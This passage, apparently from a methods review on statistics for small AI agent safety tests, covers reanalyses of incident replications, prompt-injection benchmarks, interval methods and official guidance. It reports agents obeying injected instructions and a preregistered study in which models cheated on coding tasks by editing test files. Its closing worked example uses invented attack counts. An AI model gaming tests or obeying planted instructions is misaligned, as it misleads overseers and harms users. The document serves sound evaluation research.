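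With no harm in 15 trials, the Wilson upper limit for the harm rate is 20%. Even if every model caused harm 5% of the time, a replication of this size would fail to reproduce the incident 46% of the time.

The build may also give the agent no realistic way to cause harm. To check for this, Wang and colleagues ran an inexpensive model with instructions to follow whatever it read. The check flagged 44 of the 51 replications that did not reproduce, but only 6 of the 55 supported or suggestive ones. In the flagged replications, the absence of harm is weak evidence that the five models are safe. A related problem is that an agent may avoid harm only because it cannot do the task. Feng and colleagues therefore pair each risky task with a harmless twin, and score the agent's safety only if it completes the twin in all four trials.

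In the main experiment, 57 of the 108 replications (53%) reproduced the reported harm. Wang and colleagues then retested the other 51. Of these, 23 reproduced the harm when run unchanged on older or weaker models. Another 16 did so after changes such as allowing more turns or restoring a missing product detail, with the controls changed in the same way. The paper's headline figure of 89% includes these 39.

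As with the drone flights, only the failures were retried, and the retries stopped when a model caused harm or no permitted change remained. The 89% therefore shows only what at least one model can do after several attempts. The five models' harm rates come only from the main trials, so the retries did not affect them.

### Comparing types of incident

Wang and colleagues also report that outcomes differed by type of incident. Among the types they highlight, 7 of 9 multi-agent replications and 7 of 15 supply-chain replications (in which a tool or other add-on is the source of the harm) were supported, while 11 of 12 prompt-injection replications did not reproduce.

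The first two figures count supported replications, but the third counts replications without any harm, so the three can't be compared directly. The paper reports two harmful trials out of 180 across twelve replications of prompt-injection exploits, apparently the same twelve. Two harmful trials are too few to support even one replication, so the third figure becomes 0 of 12 when it is counted the same way as the first two.

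| Comparison of supported replications | p-value |
|---|---|
| Multi-agent 7 of 9, prompt injection 0 of 12 | 0.0003 |
| Supply chain 7 of 15, prompt injection 0 of 12 | 0.008 |
| Multi-agent 7 of 9, supply chain 7 of 15 | 0.21 |

The ten groups form 45 pairs, and Wang and colleagues do not say that they planned to compare these three groups. A Bonferroni correction for all 45 pairs sets the significance threshold at 0.0011, and only the first comparison meets it. The counts support a difference between the multi-agent and prompt-injection groups but do not establish whether the supply-chain group differs from either.

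Even the difference that passes may not be due to the type of incident. Each of the ten groups is a separate simulation with its own world and tools, so the effect of the incident type cannot be separated from the effect of the simulation. The injected text reached the model in only 108 of 166 logged prompt-injection trials, and some replications lacked a product detail that the harm depended on. Three multi-agent replications added a sentence about scoring or a deadline that was not in the original reports, although they still reproduced the incidents without it.

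The name of the prompt-injection group is also misleading, because the group has 12 replications, but 43 in the whole study involve an agent following untrusted instructions. Harm rates on those 43 were 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 7% for Luna, 9% for Sol, 22% for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 28% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

Another main finding is that all five models caused more harm in replications without an attacker than in those with prompt injection, but this also depends on which groups are compared. For DeepSeek, the gap is one percentage point, 29% against 28%. If the comparison includes all 60 replications with an attacker, three of the five models caused more harm when there was an attacker. The order changes mainly because the larger group includes malicious components, which caused harm in 49% to 73% of trials.

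### Stable totals, unstable categories

*SkillSafetyBench* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) shows that a total can stay steady across runs while results for groups of cases within it change. The study tested agents on 155 cases in which files supplied with a task are meant to lead the agent into unsafe behaviour. The cases cover six risk domains and 30 narrower categories. The stability check used three runs each of 60 cases, two per category, with GPT-5.4 in the Codex scaffold. The first run came from the main evaluation and the other two were new.

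| Risk domain (10 cases each) | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misplaced trust in context | 5 | 7 | 8 |
| Exceeding authority | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Unsafe execution | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Corrupted or leaked output | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| Memory and audit | 7 | 5 | 5 |
| Knowledge and supply chain | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| All 60 cases | 25 | 25 | 29 |

The attacks succeeded 25 times in each of the first two runs, but not all on the same cases. In the second run, two domains gained a combined six successes and three others lost a combined six, so at least 12 of the 60 cases changed outcome. The domain of corrupted or leaked output had the fewest successes in the first run and the second most in both later runs.

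Sixteen of the 30 categories had the same count in all three runs, and 27 varied by at most one case. If every case were an independent draw with the average success rate of 44%, we would expect about five categories to have identical counts and 22 to vary by at most one case. If every outcome were fixed, all 30 categories would have identical counts. These cases are therefore more consistent than random draws, but much less consistent than most of the 15 incidents that Luna repeated.

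Jin and colleagues conclude that the overall success rate is reasonably stable for this agent, but treat the category results as "observed-pattern diagnostics" instead of a precise ranking. Each category has two cases, so one changed outcome moves its rate by 50 percentage points.

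## Methods proposed for analysing small samples

A category with two cases or a cell with five trials holds little information, and a poor method can make it look like much more. The most common fault is in the error bar. Bowyer and colleagues observe that published tests of language models often have no error bars, and those that do usually show the observed share of successes $\hat p$ plus or minus 1.96 standard errors:

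$$\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}}.$$

The formula relies on the central limit theorem, under which the average of many independent outcomes roughly follows a normal distribution. This approximation is poor with only a handful of trials. If an agent succeeds five times out of five, $\hat p(1-\hat p)$ is zero and the interval is 100% to 100%, as if the agent could never fail. Four successes out of five give an interval of 45% to 115%, which includes impossible success rates above 100%. Bowyer and colleagues found both faults in real results from a tool-use test with 20 questions and a mathematics competition with 15.

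### How often the usual interval misses

They also simulated tests with known success rates. They drew 100 rates evenly between 0 and 100%, and for each rate they generated 200 data sets at each of four sizes: 3, 10, 30 and 100 outcomes. At 100 outcomes the usual 95% interval contained the true rate 92.5% of the time, and it did much worse at the smaller sizes.

Under the same assumption about the rates, the interval's exact coverage is 77% for ten trials, 64% for five and 50% for three. Half of all data sets with three trials contain only successes or only failures, and for those the interval has zero width and never contains the true rate. With five trials, Wilson's interval contains the true rate 96% of the time and the Clopper-Pearson interval 99%.

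The bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the observed outcomes, did poorly in the simulations too. Resampling five successes can only produce five successes, so this interval also has zero width. Uchibeke's resampling of attack sessions has the same limitation.

### Starting from a prior

The Bayesian alternative to Wilson's interval starts from a prior, a probability distribution that describes what the researcher considers plausible before seeing the data. Combining it with the data gives an updated distribution, the posterior. For success rates the convenient choice is a beta distribution, whose density is proportional to $p^{a-1}(1-p)^{b-1}$. The probability of $x$ successes in $n$ trials is proportional to $p^x(1-p)^{n-x}$. Multiplying the two gives another beta distribution:

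$$\text{Beta}(a,b) \;\rightarrow\; \text{Beta}(a+x,\; b+n-x), \qquad \text{posterior mean} = \frac{a+x}{a+b+n}.$$

The prior therefore acts like $a+b$ earlier trials, of which $a$ succeeded. With $a=b=1$ the prior is flat, so every rate is equally plausible. The middle 95% of the posterior is called a credible interval. For someone who accepts the prior, the rate has a 95% probability of lying inside this interval. Many people wrongly interpret confidence intervals this way.

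| Successes out of five | Usual interval | Credible interval, flat prior |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 17% to 103% | 22% to 88% |
| 4 | 45% to 115% | 36% to 96% |
| 5 | 100% to 100% | 54% to 99.6% |

In the main simulation, Bowyer and colleagues drew the true rates from the same flat distribution that they used as the prior, so the Bayesian method was certain to do well. They therefore repeated the test with rates concentrated near 17%, 50% or 83%. With small samples, the Bayesian intervals were then too wide, a fairly harmless error that shrank as the samples grew.

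If an agent always succeeds at a task, the credible interval never contains its true success rate of 100%. After five successes, for example, the interval stops at 99.6%. The narrowest interval that holds 95% of the posterior runs from 61% to 100% in the same case, so it includes the true rate.

### Pairs and clusters

Bowyer and colleagues compare two language models that faced different tasks by drawing a few thousand success rates from each model's posterior and subtracting them in pairs. The middle 95% of the differences is the 95% credible interval, and the share above zero is the probability that the first model is better. With flat priors, if the first model succeeds on four of five tasks and the second on one of five, that probability is 96%.

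If both models attempted the same tasks, the analysis should allow for their tendency to succeed and fail on the same ones. The recommended method draws 10,000 combinations of two success rates and a correlation from the prior. It then weights each combination by the probability of the observed numbers of tasks solved by both models, by only one, and by neither, given that combination. In the simulations of paired tests with small samples, the intervals from every non-Bayesian method contained the true value much less often than their stated coverage.

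For clustered trials, such as attacks from the same person, each cluster $t$ gets its own success rate:

$$\theta_t \sim \text{Beta}\big(d\theta,\; d(1-\theta)\big), \qquad x_t \sim \text{Binomial}(n_t, \theta_t).$$

Here $\theta$ is the average rate the researcher wants to estimate, $n_t$ and $x_t$ are the cluster's trials and successes, and $d$ controls how similar the clusters are. $x_t$ then follows a beta-binomial distribution. This model was the only method with the right coverage at every sample size. Clustered standard errors, which Miller recommends, gave intervals that were too narrow for small samples.

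The correlation between two trials in the same cluster is $1/(1+d)$, so the prior for $d$ is also a prior for the correlation. Bowyer and colleagues use a prior that puts only a 2% probability on correlations below 0.2. This hardly matters with many clusters, but with three or four it could make the interval much wider than necessary.

### Borrowing from other groups

Suppose several language models each fly a drone mission five times and succeed in 80% of flights on average. One model succeeds all five times and another succeeds twice. Estimating each model's success rate separately gives 100% and 40%, but luck probably accounts for part of the gap.

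Partial pooling moves both estimates towards the average by using the whole group of models as the source of the prior for each one. If that prior has mean $\mu$ and is worth $\kappa$ trials, the estimate for a model with observed share $\hat p$ is

$$\frac{n}{n+\kappa}\,\hat p + \frac{\kappa}{n+\kappa}\,\mu.$$

With a prior worth ten trials at 80%, the estimated success rate for five successes out of five falls from 100% to (8 + 5)/15, or 87%, and the estimate for two out of five rises from 40% to (8 + 2)/15, or 67%. This movement towards the average, which statisticians call shrinkage, reduces the gap from 60 percentage points to 20.

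If the models' underlying rates follow this prior, the typical error (root mean square) is 17 percentage points for separate estimates, 12 for assigning every model 80%, and 10 for partial pooling. Partial pooling improves accuracy on average across the models, but for a model that really is exceptional it is less accurate than a separate estimate.

### HiBayES

Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *HiBayES*, present a framework from the UK AI Security Institute that applies partial pooling at several levels at once. They recommend it especially for evaluations with fewer than 20 data points. One worked example compares Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o in two domains, coding and reasoning, with two tests in each. If $s_{ijk}$ is the log-odds of success for language model $i$ on test $k$ in domain $j$, the levels are

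$$s_{ijk} \sim N(d_{ij}, \sigma_{\text{test}}^2), \qquad d_{ij} \sim N(m_i, \sigma_{\text{domain}}^2), \qquad m_i \sim N(\mu, \sigma_{\text{model}}^2).$$

The analysis pulls each test result towards its domain's average, each domain towards its language model's average, and each language model towards the overall average. The three $\sigma$ values set the strength of the pull, which is stronger when $\sigma$ is smaller. The software estimates all the values together by drawing thousands of samples from the posterior.

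The agent example uses GAIA, a benchmark of 165 assistant tasks at three levels of difficulty. Luettgau and colleagues ran o1 and o3-mini with different amounts of reasoning effort, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.5-preview with no reasoning effort. They planned ten trials per task and model, and collected 11,650 in all. They modelled the log-odds of success as a sum of terms for the AI model, the difficulty level, the reasoning effort and the individual task.

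Most tasks had either all successes or all failures, as in many of the coding and incident trials. An ordinary binomial model fitted this pattern poorly. A beta-binomial model, which lets the success rate vary more from cell to cell, did better on a measure of expected accuracy on new data. Its estimates indicated that more reasoning effort helped o3-mini at every difficulty level. More effort also helped o1 on easy and medium tasks, but not clearly on hard ones.

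These examples don't test the claim about very small samples. Each language model in the GAIA data had at least 789 trials, and each test in the other example had at least 257 answers. Luettgau and colleagues did not check the framework's estimates from fewer than 20 data points against known rates.

In the agent example, the analysis estimated effects of reasoning effort for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.5-preview, with intervals that included zero. But each model ran at only one level of effort, so the data contain no information about how either would respond to more. The estimates reflect the priors and the rest of the statistical model, and readers could easily mistake them for findings.

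### From five trials to sixty

*Few Trials, Many Metrics* (Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita, 2026) uses partial pooling across tasks to predict long-run reliability from short experiments. Its measures include pass^60, the chance that 60 attempts at a task all succeed. Raising a task's observed success rate to the 60th power can greatly overestimate this chance. For example, a task with an underlying success rate of 90% has a 59% chance of five successes in five attempts, which would give an estimated pass^60 of 100% when the correct figure is 0.2%.

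Tironi and colleagues instead estimate how success rates vary across tasks, using one to four beta distributions mixed together. For a single Beta($\alpha,\beta$), the result is

$$\text{pass}^{\wedge}k = \prod_{i=0}^{k-1}\frac{\alpha+i}{\alpha+\beta+i}.$$

They tested the method on 104 combinations of a language model and a set of reasoning problems, with 80 recorded trials per problem. They used five of the trials to predict results over 60 attempts, and compared the predictions with estimates from all 80. The average error fell from 12.9 to 4.8 points on one collection of mathematics problems, from 14.8 to 6.6 on another, and from 13.7 to 1.4 on 3,600 science questions. The far larger number of science questions probably helped, although the language models and the difficulty also differed.

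When a study has at least $k$ trials per task, the direct formulas for pass@$k$ and pass^$k$ are more accurate, and Tironi and colleagues recommend them. The researchers also assume that trials of the same task are independent, and their data do not include agents.

For DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym, the average success rate of 34.4% and the run-to-run variation imply a beta prior on each task's success rate that carries only about as much weight as one trial. On such tasks, partial pooling would barely change an estimate based on five trials, because the tasks differ too much for results on one to tell us much about another. The same beta distribution predicts a pass@5 of 59% and a pass^5 of 13%, while the observed figures were 53% and 15.5%, so a mixture might fit better.

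### Accuracy on the test and accuracy beyond it

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its own proposal in February 2026 as report AI 800-3. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, distinguish two quantities that people often report under one name. Benchmark accuracy is the average success rate on the questions in the test. Generalized accuracy is the average over all the questions that could have been in it:

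$$A_{\text{benchmark}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i, \qquad A_{\text{generalized}} = E[p].$$

The best estimate may be the same for benchmark accuracy, which covers only the test's own questions, and generalized accuracy, which covers similar questions too. The uncertainty differs, however, as it did between the two columns of standard errors for DeepSWE-preview. According to NIST's summary, *New Report*, a common formula divides the standard deviation of the question scores by the square root of the number of questions. The resulting interval is valid for generalized accuracy but too wide for benchmark accuracy. Two language models can therefore differ significantly on the test itself while the evidence about similar questions remains inconclusive.

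Keller and colleagues analysed simulated data and the results of 22 language models on GPQA-Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard and Global-MMLU Lite, three question-answering tests. They propose generalized linear mixed models, which in a simple form are

$$\text{log-odds}(p_{ij}) = a_i - b_j, \qquad b_j \sim N(0, \sigma^2).$$

Here $a_i$ is the ability of language model $i$ and $b_j$ is the difficulty of question $j$. The approach is "mixed" because it estimates some terms freely and treats others as draws from a shared distribution. On GPQA-Diamond, its estimates of generalized accuracy were similar to those from simple averaging, but with narrower intervals. NIST attributes the extra precision to additional assumptions, and the intervals are reliable only if those assumptions roughly hold.

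The method also shows where the variation comes from. The language models averaged about 83% on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one on word problems about tables and the other on logical fallacies. Results on the table task varied less between repeats of the same question, but more between questions, than results on the fallacy task. Adding questions would therefore be especially useful for the table task, while adding repeats would help more with the fallacy task. On GPQA-Diamond, the estimated question difficulties were only weakly related to the question writers' own difficulty labels.

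### Are the tasks a sample?

Generalized accuracy requires a larger population of tasks, and researchers disagree about whether one exists. Miller treats test questions as draws from such a population because people rarely care about the exact questions in a test. But hardly anyone draws tasks at random. Ramos-Silva and Burke chose their drone missions, and there is no list of all possible missions to draw from. Khurdi designed database tasks to produce intermediate rates of damage.

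Hardy and colleagues take a middle position, treating a benchmark's tasks as draws from the process its makers used to write and grade them. The results then extend to new tasks the same process would produce, but Hardy and colleagues caution that this does not make the benchmark representative of real-world use. NIST leaves the choice between the two kinds of accuracy to the evaluator, who should state which one a result describes.

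Treating the tasks as fixed avoids assuming a hypothetical population of tasks, but it gives a narrower interval than treating them as a sample from one. Readers will usually apply the result to other tasks, and the wider interval is better for such broad claims. Even the wider interval is probably too narrow if real work differs from the benchmark.

Allowing for the choice of problems can make intervals much wider. With 30 mathematics problems and five trials each, Tironi and colleagues' intervals are 25 to 30 points wide for this reason. For all 20 language models tested, the intervals contained the estimates from 80 trials, but this is a weak check because those estimates came from the same 30 problems and so left out the main source of uncertainty, the choice of problems.

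### When the prior decides

Using a prior worth ten trials means assuming how much the groups differ. If the prior is a beta distribution with mean $\mu$ and a weight of $\kappa$ trials, the standard deviation of the underlying rates is $\sqrt{\mu(1-\mu)/(\kappa+1)}$. With $\mu$ at 80% and $\kappa$ at 10, it is 12 percentage points. Other values of $\mu$ and $\kappa$ can give very different estimates from the same counts.

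| Standard deviation between models | Prior is worth | Estimate for 5 of 5 | Estimate for 2 of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 63 trials | 81% | 77% |
| 12 points | 10 trials | 87% | 67% |
| 25 points | 1.6 trials | 95% | 50% |

Data from hundreds of groups can show which row is right, but data from a few groups cannot. Even if a researcher knew the exact rates of four groups drawn from a normal distribution, the 95% interval for the standard deviation would run from 0.6 to 3.7 times the estimate. With two groups, it would run from 0.4 to 32 times the estimate.

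The prior for the spread then has a large influence. Luettgau and colleagues' examples with coding and reasoning tests use a prior that gives a 95% probability to a spread between domains below about 0.2 in log-odds. They describe such priors as mildly informative, but around a success rate of 80%, a spread of 0.1 is only 1.6 percentage points, which gives the group average as much weight as more than 600 trials. Results of five out of five and two out of five would then both lead to estimates of about 80%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 47% in coding and 84% in reasoning, a far larger difference than this prior makes likely. About 8,000 answers were enough to override the prior, but five trials per cell would not be. The GAIA analysis uses a wider prior for differences between language models.

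Hardy and colleagues had only two or three scaffolds per benchmark, too few to estimate scaffold effects precisely. They therefore also analysed nine benchmarks together, using the language models and scaffolds that appeared in several benchmarks to link them.

Partial pooling also assumes that, before seeing the data, there is no reason to expect any particular group to be unusual. The Mission 4 flights on PX4 break this assumption because a server defect caused many of the failures. With a prior worth ten trials at 80%, a model that passed none of its five flights would have an estimated pass rate of 53%. Using this estimate means treating the failures as mostly chance, although the defect would make the same flights fail again.

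### Where Bayesians and frequentists disagree

Frequentist methods, such as confidence intervals and Fisher's test, limit how often a procedure would give a wrong result over many repetitions. Bayesian methods give probabilities for the possible values of the quantity of interest, given the data and a prior. In very small samples, the two approaches can lead to different conclusions from the same counts.

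Suppose one agent succeeds in all three of its trials and another fails all three. With flat priors, the probability that the first is better is 98.6%, and the 95% credible interval for the difference excludes zero. Fisher's test, however, can never be significant with only three trials per agent. Bowyer and colleagues consider the test too conservative, and explain this with Altham's 1969 result that it is equivalent to a Bayesian analysis with extreme priors favouring one agent over the other. If the priors favour the second agent, the probability that the first is better falls to 95%, and the remaining 5% equals the one-sided p-value.

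Defenders of Fisher's test can reply that it limits false alarms whatever the true rates are, without requiring a prior that could be disputed. With five trials per agent, the choice between Fisher's test and the flat-prior interval makes no practical difference, because both indicate a difference between the agents for the same results: five successes against none or one, and four against none.

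Bayesians also disagree with each other about priors. Bowyer and colleagues prefer flat priors, so that only the test results determine the interval, and warn that informative priors can be arbitrary and introduce bias. In response to the charge that priors are subjective, Luettgau and colleagues argue that an explicit prior is open to criticism. They consider it unreasonable to treat all success rates as equally likely when earlier tests suggest otherwise.

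Whether to correct for multiple comparisons is also disputed. Luettgau and colleagues write that their framework needs no correction because it estimates all the differences together. Shrinkage does moderate extreme results. If one agent succeeds in five out of five trials and another in two out of five, the probability that the first is better is 97% with flat priors and 92% with the prior worth ten trials. But this protection depends on the estimated spread, whereas a Bonferroni correction limits the chance of any false alarm without such an estimate. The protection from shrinkage is also lost if the researcher analyses only the most striking comparison.

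The rule for stopping an experiment affects a frequentist p-value but not a Bayesian posterior. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) proposes to stop repeating a task once its results are consistent, and to spend the remaining trials on tasks with variable results. Suppose an agent succeeds nine times and fails three times, and a researcher tests whether its success rate exceeds 50%. The one-sided p-value is 0.07 if the researcher planned to run 12 trials, and 0.03 if the plan was to stop at the third failure. The posterior is the same under both plans. Bayesians see this as an advantage because the agent did the same thing either way. Frequentists object that a researcher who keeps checking and stops when the results look good will get false positives more often.

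One of the HiBayES rules is unsafe for small samples. Luettgau and colleagues conclude that two language models perform equally well if one credible interval lies entirely within the other. The rule would treat any two agents with the same count out of five as equally good, although matching counts are weak evidence of equality in such a small sample. It also treats partly overlapping intervals as inconclusive. The intervals for five out of five and one out of five overlap, yet the probability that the first agent is better is 99%. Calculating an interval for the difference between the agents' success rates avoids both mistakes.

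### Selection and confounding

None of these methods can correct for the way researchers chose or repeated their trials. Partial pooling would not remove the bias from repeating only the failed drone flights, because the repeats would also have raised the average of the other models.

Nor can a statistical model separate two causes that always occur together. When an attack type has a single attacker who uses no other type, as in the example from the payment contest, a hierarchical model will still print separate estimates for the type's effect $\alpha$ and the attacker's effect $\beta$. Suppose the priors for $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are normal distributions centred on zero, and the data show that the sum is $S$. The estimated effect of the type is then

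$$E[\alpha \mid S] = \frac{\sigma_\alpha^2}{\sigma_\alpha^2 + \sigma_\beta^2}\,S.$$

Half of the effect is attributed to the type if the priors give types and attackers the same spread, but only a fifth if attackers have twice the spread of types. Hardy and colleagues note more generally that hierarchical priors "cannot supply empirical identification" between unconnected parts of the data.

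## How to report a small experiment honestly

If a team repeated, dropped or regrouped trials after seeing the results, no analysis can show which ones. Readers depend on the team to tell them, and teams often report very little. Bjarnason et al. and Bowyer et al. found that many papers report scores from a single run of each task, without error bars. Government bodies began to publish rules for such tests in 2026, but the rules give the least guidance on experiments on agents.

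### What official guidance asks for

In January 2026 NIST released AI 800-2, a draft guide on testing language models and agents with automatically scored benchmarks. Its practices are voluntary, and NIST's announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, describes them as preliminary. Smith (2026), in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices for Automated AI Benchmark*, reports that the draft recommends giving confidence intervals or standard errors and not generalizing a result beyond what the benchmark covers. The comment period ended on 31 March. In early December the news page of NIST's AI center listed no final version, but it didn't list the January draft either.

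Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) describes the draft in more detail and argues that it should go further. The draft names randomness in a model's answers and the choice of test items as sources of variation, and warns that a statistical analysis may miss others, such as the format of the prompt. It suggests publishing results for each item beside the totals, and treats the release of full transcripts as an emerging practice. But it lists the number of trials per item as one setting among many, mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty.

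The Princeton researchers, who draw on the reliability study by Rabanser and colleagues, want repeated runs to be a basic requirement. They use five runs per task, and they ask evaluators to report how much each task's outcome varies and not to present a single run as proof of reliable capability. Their main argument is that two agents with the same accuracy can fail in different ways. Suppose one agent always solves the same 70 of 100 tasks, while another has a 70% chance on every task. Both will score about 70 on the first run. On a second run, the first agent's outcomes won't change, but about 42 of the other agent's will. An operator can avoid giving the first agent the 30 tasks it fails, but can't do this for the other agent because it could fail any task.

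This difference shows up across 100 tasks, so two runs are enough to see it. Judging any one task takes more than five runs, since an agent with a 70% success rate will pass all five 17% of the time.

In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union, completed *Best Practice*, a guide for outside evaluators that builds on NIST's draft. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes it as the network's first. *Best Practice* advises evaluators to choose the number of items and trials by weighing statistical power against the budget. If they adjust the test as they go, it advises them to record each change, the reason for it and its effect on the results.

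That last piece of advice would have suited the drone experiment well, but the guide doesn't cover agent evaluations, attacks on safeguards or tests of how a model tends to behave. It notes that many of its practices apply to agents anyway, and refers readers to other sources, including NIST's draft, for the rest. It also doesn't cover how to interpret results, so a team with five trials per cell can learn from it how to set up a test, but not what it can conclude from the counts.

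The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, is more demanding in principle. As the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science notes, Appendix 3 of the code's safety and security chapter requires model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Internal validity means the result is sound for the conditions tested, and external validity means it carries over to real use. Researchers would struggle to demonstrate any of the three by comparing two cells with three trials each, because the difference may be luck, the comparison covers only one task, and a repeat could easily give the opposite result.

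### What preregistration fixes

Habdank's lunar habitat showed how many comparisons a team can choose from after seeing the data. Preregistration lets readers see which comparisons the team had planned. *Criminal Career Patterns in Artificial Intelligence* (Ozer, Demir and Akbas, 2026) used preregistration in a study of 44 versions of six model families, including Claude, GPT and Gemini.

Each version attempted 20 small programming tasks. Each task had five automatic tests, one of which contradicted the written instructions, so no honest solution could pass all five. A program counted a trial as cheating if the agent changed the test file or wrote code that passed the contradictory test. Each version attempted each task only once under each of three conditions: no pressure, a message about repeated failure, and a threat of shutdown. This made 60 trials per version. The agents cheated in 1,700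 of 2,640 trials.

The team ran 37 of the versions in November 2026 in an interleaved order, so that all of them received a given task at about the same time. If the team had tested one version on Monday and another on Friday, any change in the hosting service during the week would have looked like a difference between versions. The other seven versions came from an experiment the team had run in October. The team stated in its registered plan that it would reuse those trials, but it already had their results.

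| Question | Status | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Does the version explain more of the variation in cheating than the task and the pressure? | Registered hypothesis | 44.0% against 5.2% |
| Does cheating change with release date within a family? | Registered hypothesis, no direction predicted | Odds multiplied by 0.29 per year |
| Do versions of a family resemble each other? | Registered hypothesis | Family explains 30.6% of the variation between versions (p = 0.013) |
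| How large are the changes from one version to the next? | Registered as exploratory | Five drops of 30 points or more |
| Did something change in July 2026? | Added after seeing the data | Average rate of 45% from July, 74% in the half-year before |

The plan specified the tests for the three hypotheses and a Holm correction, which compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/3, the next with 0.05/2 and the largest with 0.05, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. Like Bonferroni's method, it limits the chance of any false positive to 5%, but it is less strict. All three results were significant after the correction.

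The result for families is the weakest because it depends on the seven versions whose data predated the plan. Without them, family explains 24.7% of the variation and the p-value rises to 0.10. Ozer and colleagues report this and call the pattern moderate, explaining that the reused versions were often more extreme than the rest of their families and that removing them leaves fewer versions to compare. The October experiment had also suggested that the model matters more than the situation, so the first hypothesis in the table was partly tested on the data that had inspired it, but the gap of nearly 39 points is too large for this to matter much.

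A plan can also commit a team to a poor test. The registered test for release date treats a version's 60 trials as independent, although they resemble one another, and its p-value is extremely small. The team also computed an interval by resampling whole versions. It runs from 0.07 to 0.72, which is about six times as wide as the test implies, measured on the test's logarithmic scale. The interval still excludes 1, which would mean no change, but the evidence is much weaker than the p-value suggests.

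Here the unplanned analysis was more informative than the planned one. The registered test gave an odds ratio for cheating of 0.29 per year. The unplanned analysis showed that the whole decline comes from the 16 versions released since July 2026. Among the 28 released before then, later versions cheated more. But the team picked July after looking at the results, and they say that later releases will have to confirm the pattern.

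One trial per cell was enough for these questions because none of them was about a single cell. With 60 trials per version, the smallest detectable difference between two versions is about 26 points when their rates are near 50%. Two equally dishonest versions would differ by at least 30 points, the registered threshold for a large change, by chance in fewer than one in 500 comparisons. Sixty trials also give a useful upper limit when the observed rate is zero. GPT-6.1 Sol never cheated in its 60 trials, and the Wilson interval for its rate ends at 6%.

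### What to put in the paper

A team with few trials can follow the steps below whether or not it registered a plan. Most take only a few lines of text.

1. Print successes and trials for every cell, as in "4 of 5". A figure of 80% could also mean 400 of 500, and readers who have the counts can run any test or try any grouping themselves.

2. State how the outcomes were scored and how well the scoring worked when someone checked it. Ozer and colleagues used a keyword search to find final reports that told the user about the contradictory test, and it flagged 19% of the reports from cheating agents. When one of them read a sample by hand, the estimate rose to about 51%. An interval computed from the keyword counts would have missed that error, however many trials there were.

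3. Give an interval for every rate that the text discusses, and name the method and the unit it treats as independent, whether that is a trial, an attacker or a simulated town. The binomial interval is often too narrow. Buran and Čadek, in *Benchmarks as Random Variables*, found that repeated evaluations often vary more than binomial sampling predicts, especially with agents. Estimates from partial pooling can go beside the raw counts, together with the prior, but should not replace them.

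4. Calculate the smallest detectable difference for each comparison that the paper makes. Without it, readers cannot tell "we looked carefully and found nothing" from "we could not have found anything". The figure for single cells and the figure for totals can be very different, so a paper that discusses both needs both.

5. Account for every run, including pilots, crashes, exclusions and repeats, and give the reason and the first result for each repeat. Without these details, readers cannot spot a bias like the one in the re-flown drone missions. Ozer and colleagues do this well. They started with a list of 46 versions, lost two that were no longer on offer, excluded a pilot of 222 trials from every analysis, and finished the main run without a technical error.

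6. Say which groupings were planned, and when the team thought of the others. A date is better than an assurance, which is the practical advantage of a public registration. If there was no plan, one sentence saying so is enough.

7. Count the comparisons that the team examined, including any that the paper leaves out. A reader needs this number to apply a correction. When nobody kept count, the number of pairs in the published table is a reasonable minimum.

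8. Match each sentence to the kind of claim it makes. "Model A leaked a password" is an existence claim, and one correctly scored trial supports it. "Model A leaks passwords" sounds like a rate, so it needs a count and an interval. "Model A leaks more than Model B" needs a test of the difference between them. Words such as "safest", "immune" and "always" are claims about rates or comparisons even when no number is attached.

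### A worked example

Suppose a team tests whether four models obey instructions that an attacker has placed in a web page, an email or a file. The team writes one text for each of these three attack types and runs each model five times on each text. The numbers below are invented counts of successful attacks.

| Model | Web page | Email | File | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 1 of 15 |
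| B | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 4 of 15 |
| C | 2 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 7 of 15 |
| D | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 14 of 15 |
| Total | 8 of 20 | 13 of 20 | 5 of 20 | 26 of 60 |

The team planned to compare the models on their totals, and looked at the attack types only afterwards. Two of Model C's email trials stopped when the provider's service failed. The team reran both, and both attacks succeeded.

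A typical summary of this table might read as follows.

> Model A is the safest of the four models, with an attack success rate of only 7%, while Model D is the most dangerous at 93%. Models A and B are immune to attacks in files. Email is the most dangerous channel, and attacks in web pages succeed against Model D every time.

Every number in it is correct. The first check on its claims is the Wilson intervals for the totals, which are 1% to 30% for Model A, 11% to 52% for B, 25% to 70% for C and 70% to 99% for D. With 15 trials per model, Fisher's test has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 56 percentage points if the two rates are equally far above and below 50%. For two single cells, the corresponding difference is the 83 points given earlier.

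The next step is to count the comparisons. The totals allow six comparisons between models and three between attack types. The individual cells allow another 18 between models facing the same attack and 12 between attacks on the same model. A Bonferroni correction for all 39 comparisons sets the significance threshold at 0.0013. No comparison between two cells can reach it, because even five successes against none gives a p-value of 0.008.

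| Finding | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Every model can obey an injected instruction | At least one success against each | Well supported |
| D obeyed these texts more often than A | 14 against 1 of 15, p = 0.000003 | Well supported |
| D obeyed these texts more often than B | 14 against 4 of 15, p = 0.0005 | Well supported |
| D obeyed these texts more often than C | 14 against 7 of 15, p = 0.014 | Suggestive |
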